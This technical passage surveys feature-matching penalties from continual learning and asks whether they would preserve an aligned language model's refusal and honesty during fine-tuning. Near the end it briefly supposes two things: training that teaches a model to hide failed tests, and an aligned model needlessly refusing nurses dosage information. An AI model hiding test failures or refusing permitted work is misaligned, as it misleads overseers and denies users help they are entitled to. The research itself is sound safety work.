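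Pooling hidden states over tokens might not preserve a disposition such as refusing dangerous requests. An image classifier can ignore position because a cat is the same class anywhere in the picture. The closest equivalent of the image grid in a language model is the sequence of tokens, where position matters much more. For example, a feature that marked a request as dangerous would help the model refuse only if it were active before the answer started. If further training moved that feature from the question to the end of the answer, its sum over tokens would not change, but the model would already have complied. Douillard and colleagues chose their pooling for its score on image classes, so using it to preserve values would rest on an untested assumption.

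### Directions that mattered before

Another approach asks which changes would have hurt the old tasks and penalises those most. It replaces the plain squared distance $\Delta^\top\Delta$ with

$$D_M = \Delta^\top M\, \Delta ,$$

where $M$ is an importance matrix. If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is exact matching again. If $M$ is diagonal, each number in the hidden state has its own weight. With weights of 4 and 0 on a two-number hidden state, a shift of 1 in the first number costs 4, and a shift of any size in the second costs nothing. A full matrix can also single out directions that combine many numbers.

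An early version learned the important directions with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017), in *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*, trained one on the old task's features, with codes of 100 numbers (300 for ImageNet). They asked for two things at once: accurate reconstructions, and reconstructions from which the old classifier still gave the right answers. During later training they penalised changes in the code alone,

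$$D_{\text{code}} = \big\lVert \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h) - \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h^0) \big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's weight matrix and $\sigma$ squashes each number to between 0 and 1. For small changes this has the form $\Delta^\top M \Delta$ with $M = J^\top J$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the code with respect to the hidden state. Any change that leaves the code as it was is free.

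Rannen Triki and colleagues added this code penalty to output matching, and the gain was small. An ImageNet classifier that learned one new task (indoor scenes, birds or flowers) lost an average of 10.3 points on ImageNet under plain fine-tuning, 1.9 with output matching and 1.0 with both. Accuracy on the new tasks was 0.2 points lower than with output matching alone. They also tracked a flower classifier as it trained on birds. Its features on the flower pictures moved away from their old positions early on and later came partway back, so a measurement taken midway would have overstated the lasting drift.

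Instead of learning a code, Kang, Park and Han (2022), in *Class-Incremental Learning by Knowledge Distillation with Adaptive Feature Consolidation*, calculate a weight for each channel from the old loss. If the activations of channel $c$ change by $\Delta_c$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on an old example changes by roughly

$$\delta\mathcal{L}_c \approx \Big\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_c},\, \Delta_c \Big\rangle ,$$

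the gradient multiplied by the change and summed over the grid. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average damage:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\delta\mathcal{L}_c]\big)^2 \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_c}\Big\rVert^2}_{I_c} \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta_c\rVert^2 .$$

The factor $I_c$ depends only on the old model, so one pass over the data at the end of each step is enough to estimate it. The penalty is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell\sum_c I_{\ell,c}\lVert\Delta_{\ell,c}\rVert^2$ over layers and channels, with the weights in each layer rescaled to average one.

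Kang and colleagues' weighted penalty reached 62.2% in the test with 50 single-class steps, against PODNet's 58.0%, and 72.1% against 62.5% on 100 classes of ImageNet. The penalty compares activations at every position, so a network can apparently keep its old classes over a long sequence without being free to move activations around the image. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights. Their table gives 40.8% for the same penalty with equal weights, but that row and several others match Douillard and colleagues' results to the second decimal, so the figures probably come from the earlier paper rather than a new run.

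They also compared two anchor sets, computing the penalty on stored old images alone and on old and new images together. Adding the new images raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.7% with five stored images per class, but made no difference with 50.

Elastic feature consolidation uses a full matrix. Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2024), in *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning*, took EWC's idea of measuring how sensitive the predictions are, but applied it to the last layer's features instead of the parameters. For one input,

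$$E = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial h}^{\!\top}\right],$$

and they average $E$ over the old task's data. The penalty is

$$D_{\text{EFC}} = \Delta^\top\big(\lambda E + \eta I\big)\Delta ,$$

with $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$ in their experiments. The small term $\eta I$ discourages large movements in every direction, so no direction is entirely free.

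With $m$ classes, $E$ has at most $m-1$ directions of non-zero weight, so after ten classes it has at most 9 of the network's 512 directions. Adding random noise to the important directions changed the classifier's outputs a great deal, while adding it to all the others did not affect accuracy. When CIFAR-100 was split into ten tasks of ten classes, with no stored images, the method's final accuracy over all classes was 43.6%, compared with 34.9% for the best rival, which freezes its feature extractor after the first task. The lead over the best rival shrank from 8.7 points to 3.4 when the first task already contained 50 classes, so freedom to change helped more when the network had learned little beforehand.

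However, drift along directions that no old class needs can become harmful when new classes arrive, because their output weights may depend on a direction that the old classifier ignored. An old image whose features have drifted along that direction can then be mistaken for a member of the new class. Magistri and colleagues counter this by storing the mean and spread of each old class's features, updating the means as the features drift, and training the classifier on artificial examples drawn from these statistics. The mean updates alone added 4.3 points in the ten-task test. When the team used the importance matrix with the usual, simpler way of replaying class means, the network forgot its old tasks. *EFC++* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2025) adds a phase after training to readjust the classifiers.

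### What an importance matrix leaves out

For small changes, the matrix $E$ has an exact relationship to output anchoring:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top E\,\Delta .$$

(Magistri and colleagues leave out the factor of a half, which $\lambda$ can absorb.) Apart from the $\eta$ term, elastic feature consolidation is therefore close to a penalty on the outputs, written in terms of the hidden state. It adapts more easily to new classes than exact matching does because it drops the constraints that feature matching adds to output matching.

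Weighting directions by their effect on predictions is a poor way to preserve dispositions, because the weights depend on the data used to calculate them. If a developer calculates $E$ from coding prompts, a direction that the model needs in order to admit that a contract lacks some clause has weight only if it also affects predictions about code. Kang and colleagues' weights reach earlier layers, but they also come from a loss on particular examples. Calculating the weights from alignment data would be better, though they would still reflect only the situations in those data. A developer could do this once and publish one number per channel, so that others could protect the model during fine-tuning without the data.

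Strong habits raise a further difficulty. Take a model that chooses between refusing, with probability $p$, and complying. If $w_{\text{r}}$ and $w_{\text{c}}$ are the output weights for the two, the matrix works out as

$$E = p(1-p)\,(w_{\text{r}} - w_{\text{c}})(w_{\text{r}} - w_{\text{c}})^\top .$$

The factor in front is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so the penalty for the same shift is 90 times smaller at the higher probability. This estimate is accurate for small shifts, which barely change a near-certain refusal, but too low for large ones. Even for the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the estimate is 0.14 and the true divergence is 0.23. Over a long fine-tuning run, a model's firmest dispositions could therefore have the weakest protection.

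Researchers have also chosen directions in language models in other ways. Some use the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, which represents each hidden state as a combination of a few active features, and others use a single direction linked to a trait.

### Keeping the old features recoverable

The loosest condition does not ask the hidden state to stay where it was. It asks only that some function can recover the old hidden state from the new one. Gomez-Villa and colleagues train a small network $m$, the projector, alongside the model and penalise

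$$D_{\text{proj}} = -\frac{m(h)^\top h^0}{\lVert m(h)\rVert\,\lVert h^0\rVert}.$$

The model can add any feature that $m$ can ignore. If $m$ is a matrix, for example, changes in its null space (the directions that it maps to zero) add no penalty. Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2021) independently reached the same idea in *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners*, with a method called CaSSLe. They argue that if a predictor can calculate the old features exactly from the new ones, the new features contain at least as much information as the old. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* adds that placing the predictor only on the new model's side also keeps the features from collapsing.

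Both groups worked with self-supervised image models, which learn without labels by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, and measured success with linear probes. After training on CIFAR-100 in four parts, Gomez-Villa and colleagues' models scored 54.8% with plain fine-tuning (no penalty), 57.8% with exact feature matching and 59.7% with the projector. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, exact matching scored 36.6%, which was worse than plain fine-tuning at 39.1%, and the projector scored 42.3%.

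They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare each network's features on the first part of CIFAR-100 before and after the later training. CKA equals 1 when all the pictures keep the same similarities to one another, even if the features have rotated as a whole. CKA was 0.72 with exact matching and 0.82 with the projector, so by this measure the looser penalty preserved the old representation better.

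Fini and colleagues compared several degrees of freedom on CIFAR-100, split into five parts, using three self-supervised training methods (SimCLR, Barlow Twins and BYOL). The figures are probe accuracies in per cent.

| Penalty | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Pooled sums (as in PODNet) | 51.3 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| Direction only (as in LUCIR) | 52.5 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
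| CaSSLe without the predictor | 52.6 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| CaSSLe | 58.3 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| All data at once | 65.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 |

The predictor accounts for most of CaSSLe's lead. Pooled sums do slightly worse than the direction-only constraint with every training method, so PODNet's advantage did not carry over even to a different way of training image models. Plain fine-tuning forgot at most one point on CIFAR-100, so the gains there are mostly in learning. On 100 ImageNet classes, CaSSLe cut forgetting from 8.1 points to 2.2 with SimCLR and from 10.7 to 1.3 with Barlow Twins.

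Like Proxy-FDA, this approach can miss changes that mislead the later layers. Suppose training reverses the sign of the final hidden state, so that $h = -h^0$. A projector that reverses it back minimizes the penalty, but a frozen unembedding now gives every token the opposite score. If refusal had probability 0.9 and compliance 0.1, the two would swap. The loss on the new data would prevent such a large change in a real model, but smaller rotations could keep both that loss and the penalty low. Training normally discards the projector at the end, and no other part of the model has learned to undo the change. CaSSLe's predictor is a two-layer network with 2,048 hidden units, so it can recover information that the model's own later layers could not use.

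Fini and colleagues argue that this is acceptable in their setting because a linear classifier trained afterwards gains little from keeping the features fixed.

### The price of holding features still

All of these methods assume that strict matching reduces plasticity. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, varied the strictness. They split 100 ImageNet classes into 20 tasks of five classes and trained a randomly initialized 18-layer image network on the tasks in order. After each task, they ran the same images from the first task through the network and recorded its representation drift, the change in its hidden states on those images.

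Replay alone mixed 300 stored training images of every past class into each new task. Accuracy on the first task stayed high to the end, but the hidden states drifted further with every task, and the deeper layers drifted faster than the shallow ones. Learning without Forgetting produced less drift. EWC with a very strong penalty almost froze the hidden states, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

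Si and Qin then added feature matching to replay. They stored the network's activations on the first-task images at the last two of its four stages and penalised any departure from them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} + \lambda_a \left\langle \frac{\lVert h_\ell - h_\ell^0\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert h_\ell^0\rVert^2} \right\rangle ,$$

averaged over the images and the two stages. Everything else stayed the same, and they trained ten networks for each setting. As $\lambda_a$ increased, the hidden states drifted less, accuracy on the first task held steady, and the network learned new tasks less well. Across the different settings, networks whose hidden states drifted more also did better on the new tasks.

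The penalty reduced plasticity without improving the behaviour Si and Qin measured, because replay was already protecting that behaviour. They did not test whether the penalty preserved anything that first-task accuracy doesn't capture, which would be the reason to use it on an aligned model. They also caution that the penalty changes the optimisation problem in other ways, and that a different kind of anchoring might suppress drift with less loss of plasticity.

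Much of the drift under replay preserved the relations between images. In all but the shallowest stage, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between one task and the next and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, although the individual vectors had moved a long way. Features can rotate together like this without harm if the later layers adapt to the change, and replay trains those layers to adapt on the stored images. A disposition would survive the same drift only if the layers that express it also adapted, including on kinds of prompt that replay never covers.

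The harm from strict matching in this experiment is probably close to the worst case. The stored activations came from a network that had learned five classes, and the penalty held it to features that suited those five while it learned 95 more. A model that starts with broader features should lose less, as CLIP did under LDIFS, although the hidden-state penalty hurt Alssum and colleagues' language model more.

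## How are hidden states matched in a language model?

Suppose that a developer wants an aligned chat model to learn a hospital's procedures without losing its dispositions, and trains a LoRA adapter with a feature-matching penalty. Each training step uses two batches of text, one from the new task and one from the anchor set:

1. Run a batch of hospital questions and answers through the model and compute the task loss.
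2. Switch the adapter off, which turns the network back into the reference model. Run a batch of anchor texts through it and record the hidden states at the chosen layers and tokens.
3. Switch the adapter on, run the same anchor texts again and record the hidden states at the same places.
4. Multiply the distance between the two sets of hidden states by $\lambda$ and add it to the task loss.
5. Compute the gradient of the sum and update the adapter.

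For one anchor text, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|\,|T|}\sum_{\ell\in S}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{\lVert h_{\ell,t}-h^0_{\ell,t}\rVert_2^2}{s_{\ell,t}} ,$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, $S$ and $T$ are the chosen layers and tokens, and $s_{\ell,t}$ is a scale. Setting the scale to 1 gives the raw squared distance.

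In steps 2 and 3, both passes process the same stored text and the model generates none, so each token in one pass lines up with the same token in the other. A new adapter normally contributes nothing before its first update, so the two sets of hidden states start out identical and the penalty initially has no gradient. The penalty starts to affect training only once the new task has changed the model.

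If the reference never changes, the developer can run step 2 once and store the results. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *GeRe* for 1,000 texts of up to 562 tokens. At two bytes per number, the hidden states from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take at most 4.6 GB. The logits for the same tokens would take about 144 GB, so for their logit-matching runs they recalculated the logits from the stored hidden states.

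### Which text to use as anchors

Mukhoti and colleagues used the new task's own images as anchors for LDIFS. GeRe instead uses general text: the first thousand entries in a file of pretraining data. These include a fitness coach's blog post, a botanical catalogue entry and an advertisement for offices in Birmingham. Text like this is easy to collect, but little of it would lead a model to refuse a request or admit that it doesn't know something.

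Two methods that deliberately damage part of a model but must preserve the rest provide some evidence of how far the effects of such anchors extend. Both use a "retain" term, which is a form of feature matching.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduces RMU, a method for removing knowledge that could help someone make biological or cyber weapons. On hazardous text, RMU pushes the hidden states at one layer towards a large random vector. On Wikipedia articles, its retain term penalises the squared distance between the hidden states at that layer and those of a frozen copy of the original model. With the chat model Yi-34B, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. But accuracy on the exam's virology section fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is below chance, and on computer security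 from 84.0% to 46.0%. Matching on encyclopedia articles did not protect these related subjects. Hospital training would not target them as RMU does, so the loss in accuracy should be smaller.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) applies a similar pair of losses to harmful answers. It trains an adapter until the hidden states on such answers are nearly perpendicular to the original model's, while a retain term keeps the hidden states on ordinary conversations close to the original's. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average compliance with harmful requests across ten tests, most of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The score on a conversation test fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

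The circuit-breaker method radically changed the hidden states on harmful text while a penalty held those on ordinary conversation in place. This is a good result for safety, but it also means that matching on ordinary text may not preserve everything else. A different kind of training could remove refusals while the hidden states on ordinary text stay matched. To preserve refusal in Llama-3, the circuit-breaker method's retain set included refusals and prompts that only sound dangerous, as well as ordinary conversations. Leaving the refusals out made the model harder to attack but less capable.

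### Layers

A penalty at layer 10 sends gradients only to layers 1 to 10, so training can still change the later layers to produce different answers from the same hidden states. RMU avoids this problem by updating only three layers. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, it computes the loss at layer 7 and updates layers 5 to 7. The rest stay frozen, much like the classifier in less-forgetting learning. Ordinary fine-tuning usually puts adapters in every layer, so matching hidden states only at a middle layer constrains the model's answers weakly.

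GeRe matches the last layer, which protects the predictions but lets the earlier computation change. Circuit-breaker training on Llama-3 used layers 10 and 20 of 32. A developer who wants to preserve both the internal computation and its effect on the answer has reason to apply the penalty at several layers, as LDIFS does.

### Why size matters

A raw squared distance applied across several layers protects mainly the layers where hidden states are large, because the same relative change adds more to the loss there. If fine-tuning changes a hidden state with a norm (length) of 10 by 5%, the error has length 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the loss. The same 5% change to a hidden state with a norm of 300 has length 15 and adds 225, which is 900 times as much.

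Real models have bigger gaps in norm than this. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that in several models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports an average norm of 9.26 at the first point measured in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 941.86 at the last. The same relative error would produce a squared-error loss about 10,000 times larger at the last point than at the first.

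The same problem occurs across token positions. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, describe how a few coordinates at a single token, usually the first, grow to hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), the norm at the first token peaks at 310 times the usual size in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 times in Gemma-3-12B.

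If every hidden state in a 500-token anchor text changes by the same 5%, the first token accounts for 99.5% of the raw penalty at the Llama layer where its hidden state is 310 times as large as the others. It is also the least informative token to match, because its hidden state is identical for every anchor text. Llama's tokenizer starts every text with the same marker, and a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Adding more anchor texts would therefore mostly repeat the same constraint.

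Later layers rescale their input, so a developer can leave the first token out of the loss or divide each squared distance by $\lVert h^0_{\ell,t}\rVert^2$. With the division, both hidden states in the example above add 0.0025 to the loss. Unusually large coordinates can still matter, since the *Primer* reports that removing them hurts performance, but they should not dominate the loss.

Cosine distance is the other common choice, and it is equivalent to the relative squared distance as long as the norms stay the same. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that norms within a layer vary little between inputs, by about 2.5% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so hidden states differ mainly in direction. The two penalties differ if training changes the norms. For example, circuit-breaker training does not control the norms directly, and they often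 rose sharply on harmful text.

### GeRe: matching within a band

GeRe loosens the match one coordinate at a time. Zhang and colleagues ran their 1,000 texts through the untuned model and computed the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each coordinate of the last hidden state. Two thresholds, $\tau_k^- = m_k - \sigma_k$ and $\tau_k^+ = m_k + \sigma_k$, divide its values into low, middle and high. The threshold-based margin loss is zero as long as a coordinate stays in its original band:

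$$D_k = \begin{cases} \max(h_k - \tau_k^-,\,0) & \text{if } h^0_k < \tau_k^- \\ \max(h_k - \tau_k^+,\,0) + \max(\tau_k^- - h_k,\,0) & \text{if } \tau_k^- \le h^0_k \le \tau_k^+ \\ \max(\tau_k^+ - h_k,\,0) & \text{if } h^0_k > \tau_k^+ . \end{cases}$$

For a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a value that was 1.4 in the reference model can rise to 5 without penalty, but a fall to 0.7 adds a penalty of 0.3. A value that was 0.9 can change to −0.9 without penalty. If the values follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie in the middle band between −1 and 1.

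The team trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 15 tasks in a row, mostly classifying sentiment and topics or judging whether one sentence follows from another. In every run except the first, they also trained it to predict the words of the 1,000 general texts, as in ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last task. The three feature penalties have a weight of 100 in full training and 1 with LoRA, the settings the team used for its later comparisons.

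| Added to the task loss | Full training: MMLU | Full training: 15 tasks | LoRA: MMLU | LoRA: 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.3 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 73.4 |
| General text | 50.5 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 75.5 |
| General text and logit matching (KL) | 51.0 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
| General text and absolute distance (L1) | 58.0 | 72.4 | 61.5 | 73.4 |
| General text and squared distance (L2) | 60.7 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
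| General text and threshold margin | 60.7 | 74.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |

The untuned model scored 66.5% on MMLU. In full training, matching hidden states worked much better than matching logits, even at a weight of 1. At that weight, the model trained to match hidden states by squared distance scored 55.0% on MMLU and 67.5% on the tasks. With LoRA, squared distance and logit matching gave scores less than a point apart.

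The gap may be large partly because the KL penalty was too weak, since Zhang and colleagues tried several weights for the feature penalties but only one for the KL penalty. Both kinds of penalty act at the very end of the network, where they differ mainly in how they weight errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few extreme values dominate the probabilities after softmax, whereas the hidden state preserves finer detail. That seems plausible, and it would matter for a disposition that rarely shows in the most likely token.

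It is less clear that the threshold margin improves on plain matching. In full training it tied with squared distance on MMLU and scored 1.5 points higher on the tasks. With LoRA it scored 3.6 points higher on MMLU. But when the team guaranteed four general texts in every batch of 64, the margin reached 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for squared distance and 65.2% for plain absolute distance. The experiment started from a model without alignment training and did not cover refusal or honesty.

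### SAE-FD: matching features from a dictionary

*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches hidden states in different coordinates instead of loosening the match. A network can represent more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, so each coordinate contributes to many concepts, and holding one coordinate fixed also blocks unrelated changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) should separate the concepts. The paper's SAE turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, only a small share of which are active for any given input.

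They trained the SAE once on each original model and then froze it. Its input is the last layer's final update to the residual stream, before the addition. After each task, they ran 200 of that task's examples through the model and stored these vectors for every token. During later tasks, each training step draws a few stored examples, runs them through the current model, and encodes the old and new vectors with the same SAE. Call the results $f^0$ and $f$. The penalty adds two terms:

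$$D_{\text{SAE}} = \left(1 - \frac{f^\top f^0}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert f^0\rVert}\right) + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A}\big(f_k - f^0_k\big)^2 ,$$

where $A$ is the set of features that were active in the stored vector. The cosine term preserves the overall direction, and the other term preserves the strength of the active features. Both use the values before the SAE sets negative ones to zero, because a feature at exactly zero would pass no gradient back.

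The cosine term covers all 32,768 values, so switching on a new feature slightly increases the loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss leaves inactive features free for new tasks, but this is true only of the second term.

The method was tested on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Backward transfer is the average change in score on the earlier tasks, measured from when the model finishes learning each one to the end of the sequence. A value of zero means no net forgetting.

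| Model | Version | Average score (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Raw squared distance | 51.31 | −0.96 |
| Vicuna-7B | SAE-FD | 53.50 | −0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | Raw squared distance | 56.80 | −3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | SAE-FD | 57.13 | −1.47 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cosine term only | 51.29 | −0.51 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Active-feature term only | 52.57 | −0.84 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Fixed $\lambda$ = 1 | 51.41 | −2.38 |
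| LLaMA-2-7B | SAE-FD (adaptive $\lambda$) | 52.70 | −0.46 |

Most of the benefit comes from matching hidden states, with or without the dictionary. On Vicuna, plain LoRA training had a backward transfer of −15.4. Raw matching reduced the forgetting to under a point, and the dictionary reduced it by another 0.27. On Mistral, the dictionary more than halved the forgetting that remained with raw matching, which is stronger evidence that it helps. Differences of half a point are probably noise. In the main comparison, the same method on Mistral scored 57.80 with a backward transfer of −1.63. On LLaMA-2, small changes to one setting moved backward transfer between −0.94 and +0.63 in no consistent order.

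The frozen SAE also fits the model slightly less well as training goes on. On Vicuna, it explained 94.7% of the variance in the vectors for TRACE texts at the start and 90.3% after the eighth task. Training took 1.85 times as long as with plain LoRA. SAE features have also served as a constraint in preference training, where the aim is closer to preserving values than to remembering tasks.

### Setting the strength

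The size of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret without the rest of the formula. RMU used retain weights of 350, 1,200 and 1,600 for three models. Averaging over the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state instead of summing over them makes the penalty 4,096 times smaller, and an unnormalized distance grows with the norms of the hidden states at the chosen layer.

The effect of changing the strength can also depend on the kind of training. In full training, raising the weight of the threshold margin in GeRe from 1 to 100 improved scores on both MMLU and the new tasks. With LoRA, the same increase raised MMLU by 0.6 points but cut the average on the 15 new tasks from 75.1% to 63.9%.

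SAE-FD adjusts $\lambda$ during training so that the penalty makes up a chosen share $\rho$ of the total loss. The target value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{D_{\text{SAE}}} ,$$

with $\rho$ = 0.15. The method moves $\lambda$ gradually towards this target and keeps it between 0.2 and 10. On LLaMA-2 it started at 10 in each of the first three tasks with a penalty and ended those tasks at 0.20, 4.80 and 0.97. The fixed version in the table used a weight of 1 throughout, so some of the advantage of the adaptive version may come from a stronger penalty, not from the adapting. A fixed weight of 5 would have been a useful comparison.

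The rule can weaken the pull back towards the reference as the model drifts. If the hidden states have drifted a distance $d$ and the penalty is $d^2$, a fixed $\lambda$ gives a pull of $2\lambda d$, which grows with the drift. If $\lambda$ follows the target exactly, the pull is proportional to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}/d$, so it shrinks as $d$ grows. Once $\lambda$ reaches its lower limit of 0.2, the pull grows with the drift again. GeRe's optional dynamic weight, which makes the penalty as large as the task loss, also weakens the pull, but has no stated limit. For a disposition that must survive a long run, a fixed weight on a relative distance looks safer, although these experiments don't test that.

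### Matching attention instead

Hidden states are what a network has computed for each token, and attention weights show which earlier tokens each part of the network used to compute them. He, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *SEEKR* that a later model regained some of its performance on old tasks when it answered questions using an older model's attention weights. Lu, Zhou and colleagues likewise identify attention drift as a primary source of forgetting in image models in *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers*.

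SEEKR adds a KL penalty on attention weights. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, the units that compute these weights, and SEEKR matches 128 of them. It selects heads whose weights strongly affect the loss on old tasks and have changed a lot during training. Most of these heads are in the middle and deep layers. To save memory, SEEKR compares the weights at only 100 token positions per text.

He and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on TRACE with 1% of the old training data available for replay. With replay and logit matching, the model averaged 49.2% with a backward transfer of −8.3. Adding attention matching on selected heads raised the average to 55.0% and backward transfer to −2.6. Randomly chosen heads gave 53.3% and −4.6, so most of the gain did not depend on which heads were matched. Constraining the network's internal attention therefore helped even when its outputs were already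 constrained on the same texts. Attention matching is still a partial constraint, because a head can attend to the same words and pass on different information about them.

### Which model to hold on to

GeRe compares every later model with the untuned one. SAE-FD records new anchors from the current model after each task, and SEEKR likewise uses the model from the end of each old task. Using these later models makes sense for remembering tasks, since the original model had not yet learned them.

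Refreshed anchors leave a serious gap in preserving alignment. SAE-FD has no anchors during the first task, so nothing resists drift. If that task weakens refusals, every anchor recorded afterwards comes from the weakened model, and the penalty preserves the weaker refusals. Similarly, if coding data taught a model to hide failed tests, the penalty could preserve that behavior.

Drift can also accumulate. Suppose a penalty keeps the hidden states within 5% of a reference, and the developer replaces the reference with the newly trained model's states after each of eight rounds. The model could end up 40% away from the aligned one if every change pointed the same way, or about 14% away if the changes were all at right angles. A fixed reference would keep it within 5%. SAE-FD drifts less than this example suggests because it keeps its older anchors alongside the new ones.

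LoRA makes it easy to lose the fixed reference by accident. If a developer merges each finished adapter into the weights before training the next, switching off the new adapter restores the model from the previous round, not the original aligned model. The developer can avoid this by keeping the original weights or the hidden states they produced on the anchors.

A fixed reference also preserves the aligned model's flaws. If that model refuses to tell nurses the maximum safe dose of a drug, anchors that contain such refusals will work against the hospital's training. The developer could remove those anchors, or correct the flaw before freezing the model and test the result. The developer could also use the fixed aligned model as the reference for prompts about honesty and refusal, and refreshed anchors for tasks learned since. The two sets of prompts must not overlap, because the penalties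 would pull the same hidden state towards two different targets.

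## What can output matching on a finite prompt set miss?

Suppose the hospital model trains with output anchoring on 1,000 coding prompts, and at the end its predictions on all of them still agree with the reference model's. Its hidden states may have changed anyway, in ways that may alter what it tells a nurse. Feature matching on the same prompts would catch only some of these changes.

### From a hidden change to a changed prediction

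With its unembedding frozen, a language model behaves like the earlier digit classifier. If training changes the final hidden state on a prompt by $\Delta$, the gap between the logits of tokens $s$ and $t$ changes by

$$(w_s - w_t)^\top \Delta .$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so an output penalty on the prompt depends on the hidden-state change $\Delta$ only through its components along the differences between output vectors. For example, if a hidden state has three numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, "Yes" with the output vector (1, 0, 0) and "No" with (0, 1, 0), the difference between the vectors is (1, −1, 0). A hidden-state change of (2, 2, 5) has no component along that difference, so the probabilities do not change.

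Llama's much larger vocabulary leaves no such room at the last layer, but KL divergence can still be close to zero when a change affects only unlikely tokens. Suppose a hidden change raises the logit of one token, which would begin a false answer, by 3 and barely moves the others. On a coding prompt where that token has a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 0.000016. On a medical prompt where the token's probability starts at 0.1, the same hidden change raises it to 0.69, and the divergence is 0.77. Output matching on an anchor set of coding prompts would therefore barely penalize the change. The squared distance between hidden states is the same on both prompts.

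Output matching can miss more changes in earlier layers. A small change $\Delta_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ shifts the gap by about $r(x)^\top \Delta_\ell$, where the readout $r(x)$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to that layer's hidden state. The readout varies with the prompt because attention and the non-linear units in later layers respond to the rest of the text, so a change that has no effect on the answer to a coding prompt may change the answer to a medical prompt.

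### Two prompts and one small update

A model with a two-number hidden state is enough to compare the penalties. Let $h = Wx$, where $W$ starts as the identity matrix. Prompt $a$ is (1, 0) and prompt $b$ is (0, 1). The readout is (1, 0) for $a$ and (0, 1) for $b$, so each prompt has an output of 1 before training. The anchor set contains only $a$.

Training adds an update $uv^\top$ to $W$, with $u = (0, 1)$. This has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1. It changes the hidden state on an input $x$ by

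$$\Delta(x) = (v^\top x)\, u .$$

The readout for $a$ ignores the second number, which is the only one $u$ changes, so the output on $a$ stays at 1 whatever $v$ is.

| $v$ | Change in output on $a$ | Feature penalty on $a$ | Change in output on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With $v = (1, 1)$, the hidden state on $a$ moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the output on $b$ doubles. Output anchoring on $a$ adds no penalty, whereas feature matching adds a penalty of 1. Hidden states on the anchors can therefore reveal damage elsewhere that the outputs on the same anchors do not.

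With $v = (0, 1)$, the output on $b$ doubles again, but the update changes nothing on $a$ at any layer. Both penalties are therefore zero, and comparing more layers would not help.

With $v = (1, 0)$, both outputs stay the same, but the feature-matching penalty is still 1. If the new task needed that second number on prompts like $a$, the penalty would obstruct harmless learning. Si and Qin's networks learned new tasks less well as the matching grew stricter, possibly in part because the matching penalized changes of this kind.

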